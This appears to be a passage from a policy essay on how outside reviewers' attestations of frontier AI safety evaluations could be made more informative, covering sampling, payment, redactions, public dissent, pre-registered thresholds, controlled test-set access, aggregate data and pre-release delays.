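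The advice also raises doubts about the design of Meta's studies. Meta used its own staff in its cyber study, but AI company employees may be more technically skilled than many attackers. Its chemical and biological study tested planning an attack on paper, and many of the people interviewed were very sceptical that this is a good substitute for the real task. Better reporting wouldn't have fixed either problem, but it would have helped readers decide how much they mattered.

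### What makes an attestation informative?

McCaslin and colleagues don't specify what an independent party has to say about the evidence it saw. "We have reviewed the rubric" might be enough to earn the developer credit, even if the reviewer spent ten minutes on the rubric and thought it was poor. An invented attestation shows how much more a reviewer could say in a few lines:

> We received all 300 questions, the rubric and the model's answers. We picked 60 answers at random and marked them without seeing the autograder's marks. We agreed with it on 52. The developer paid us a fixed fee in advance. It could remove hazardous details from this statement but not our findings, and it removed the name of one pathogen. Two of us think the marking was fair. The third thinks it was too strict on questions about equipment.

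This would give an attacker almost no help. Readers would learn that the agreement was 87%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and which type of question to ask about.

#### What the reviewer saw and who chose it

Reviewers can judge from the questions alone whether a test suits the threat, but they need the model's answers to judge whether the marking was fair. Their attestation should therefore list the material they saw and name the model version that produced any results. The reviewers of gpt-oss, for example, received early results from a different model.

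Who chooses the sample matters as much as its size. Suppose the autograder badly mismarked 20 of the 300 answers. A reviewer who picked 60 at random would have only about a 1% chance of missing all 20, but a developer who picked the 60 could leave out all 20. The developer can also steer a review by limiting the questions it covers. If the reviewer is allowed to comment on the method but not on the threshold, the attestation should say so, because readers may otherwise assume the reviewer approved both.

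#### Who paid

METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do give it free model access and tokens. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that needs access to the next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer.

A paid review can still be useful, especially if the fee is fixed beforehand and the developer can't get it back after a bad result. But readers need to know about the fee. METR labels each of its assessments either "partnership" or "no company involvement", as with DeepSeek-R1, and other evaluators could easily do the same.

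#### Who could edit the text

METR states at the start of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a hosted coding model, that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Lawyers can check for confidential information, but it is harder to see why a communications team should be able to veto a safety assessment. A better contract would list the kinds of information the developer may remove and set a deadline after which the reviewer could publish.

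METR's report on GPT-5, another hosted model, shows how a reviewer can describe cuts without revealing what was in them. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what it had redacted:

- further details and specific wording about an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some background on an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August

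Sato added that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. He considered this kind of review reasonable for a public report that wasn't meant as formal oversight.

The list is useful because readers can connect each cut to a part of the argument. The checklist is probably the most important item. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that its measurements of the model weren't misleading. So the cuts included details about evidence METR had relied on, which a reader told only of "minor redactions" couldn't have known.

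The list of cuts would be even more useful if it gave the length of each one, who asked for it and why. It also belongs in the report, since many readers won't see a forum comment. Readers still have to trust METR that the cuts made no difference, although that is easier than trusting the company that wanted them.

#### Whether the reviewer could disagree in public

A favourable attestation means less if the developer could have blocked a critical one. Suppose ten developers each hire a reviewer, four of the reviewers find serious problems, and the developers keep those four reviews private. The public would see only six favourable attestations. If all ten reviewers had announced their reviews at the start, people could at least ask what had happened to the other four.

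Disagreement among the reviewers can also be informative. In a sample text by McCaslin and colleagues, an outside panel votes 2 to 1 for the developer's risk rating, and the developer reports the vote and responds to the dissenter's concerns. If the objection contains hazardous information, the reviewer could publish the vote and send the reasons to a government institute.

### Other remedies

An attestation depends on a few people whom the developer has usually chosen. Four other remedies rely less on their judgement or let more people check the evidence.

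| Remedy | Problem solved | Cost | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering thresholds before testing | The developer can change the threshold after seeing the score | Some staff time before testing | A fixed rule can give the wrong answer if a test turns out to be flawed |
| Controlled access to test sets | Outsiders can't judge private questions or rubrics | Vetting people, protecting the data, and the risk of a leak | Whoever controls access can exclude critics |
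| Releasing aggregate data | Readers can't tell how strong a result is | Very little, since the developer already has the numbers | Averages can hide a few dangerous answers |
| Delay between report and release | Nobody can recall the weights after finding a mistake | Lost time, especially if rivals don't wait | Without the weights, outsiders can't test much |

#### Registering thresholds

Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of following a fixed rule. They suggest that the developer publicly register which results would point to a higher risk rating. The developer would not be bound by this list, but would have to explain any departure from it.

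A rule can also keep a single faulty benchmark from determining the result. In a sample text by McCaslin and colleagues, for example, the developer would raise its risk rating if at least three of five signs appeared. One sign is that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that most of an expert panel wants stronger safeguards.

Registration doesn't help if the developer has already tried the tests informally and knows roughly how the model will do. The developer could reduce this problem by registering its thresholds before it finishes training the model.

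#### Controlled access

Vetted researchers with controlled access to a developer's private questions, such as those in OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, could check the marking and test other models on the same questions. But a developer that followed the Frontier Model Forum's guidance would probably not share private datasets widely, even among trusted researchers.

A developer shouldn't be the only one to decide who counts as trusted, because it could favour friendly researchers without formally rejecting a critic. An outside body could hold the test questions and publish its access rules and the number of applications it refused. The questions could still leak, and one leak could spoil the test for later models, so this arrangement makes most sense for tests that strongly influence a release decision.

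#### Aggregate data

Releasing aggregate data is the easiest of the four remedies and should usually come first. It would have fixed much of the problem with Meta's Llama 3 study. If Meta still has the scores, it could publish the group sizes and averages now.

The objection that averages can hide dangerous results is a reason to publish more numbers. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run. They recommend reporting the maximum as well as the average in most cases, because one very dangerous answer can matter more than many poor ones. But aggregate data can't show whether the questions were good, so it works best with an attestation or controlled access.

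#### A delay before release

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report how long their staff had to consider the results, because staff had only hours or days in some past releases. A public delay before release would give outsiders time to consider them too. Even two weeks would be enough to notice a mismatch like the one between OpenAI's two accounts of the gpt-oss cyber ranges, and to ask which was right.

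Outsiders could do more if the developer offered a hosted version during the delay, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. The British and American institutes couldn't run all their usual tests on it, but they learned more than they could have from a report alone.

The delay hurts a developer most when its rivals release similar models without waiting, and it achieves little unless the developer is prepared to postpone the release. If the developer has already announced a date and promised the weights to partners, outside comments may only change the wording of the report. The developer could make the delay more credible by saying beforehand what kind of finding would stop the release.
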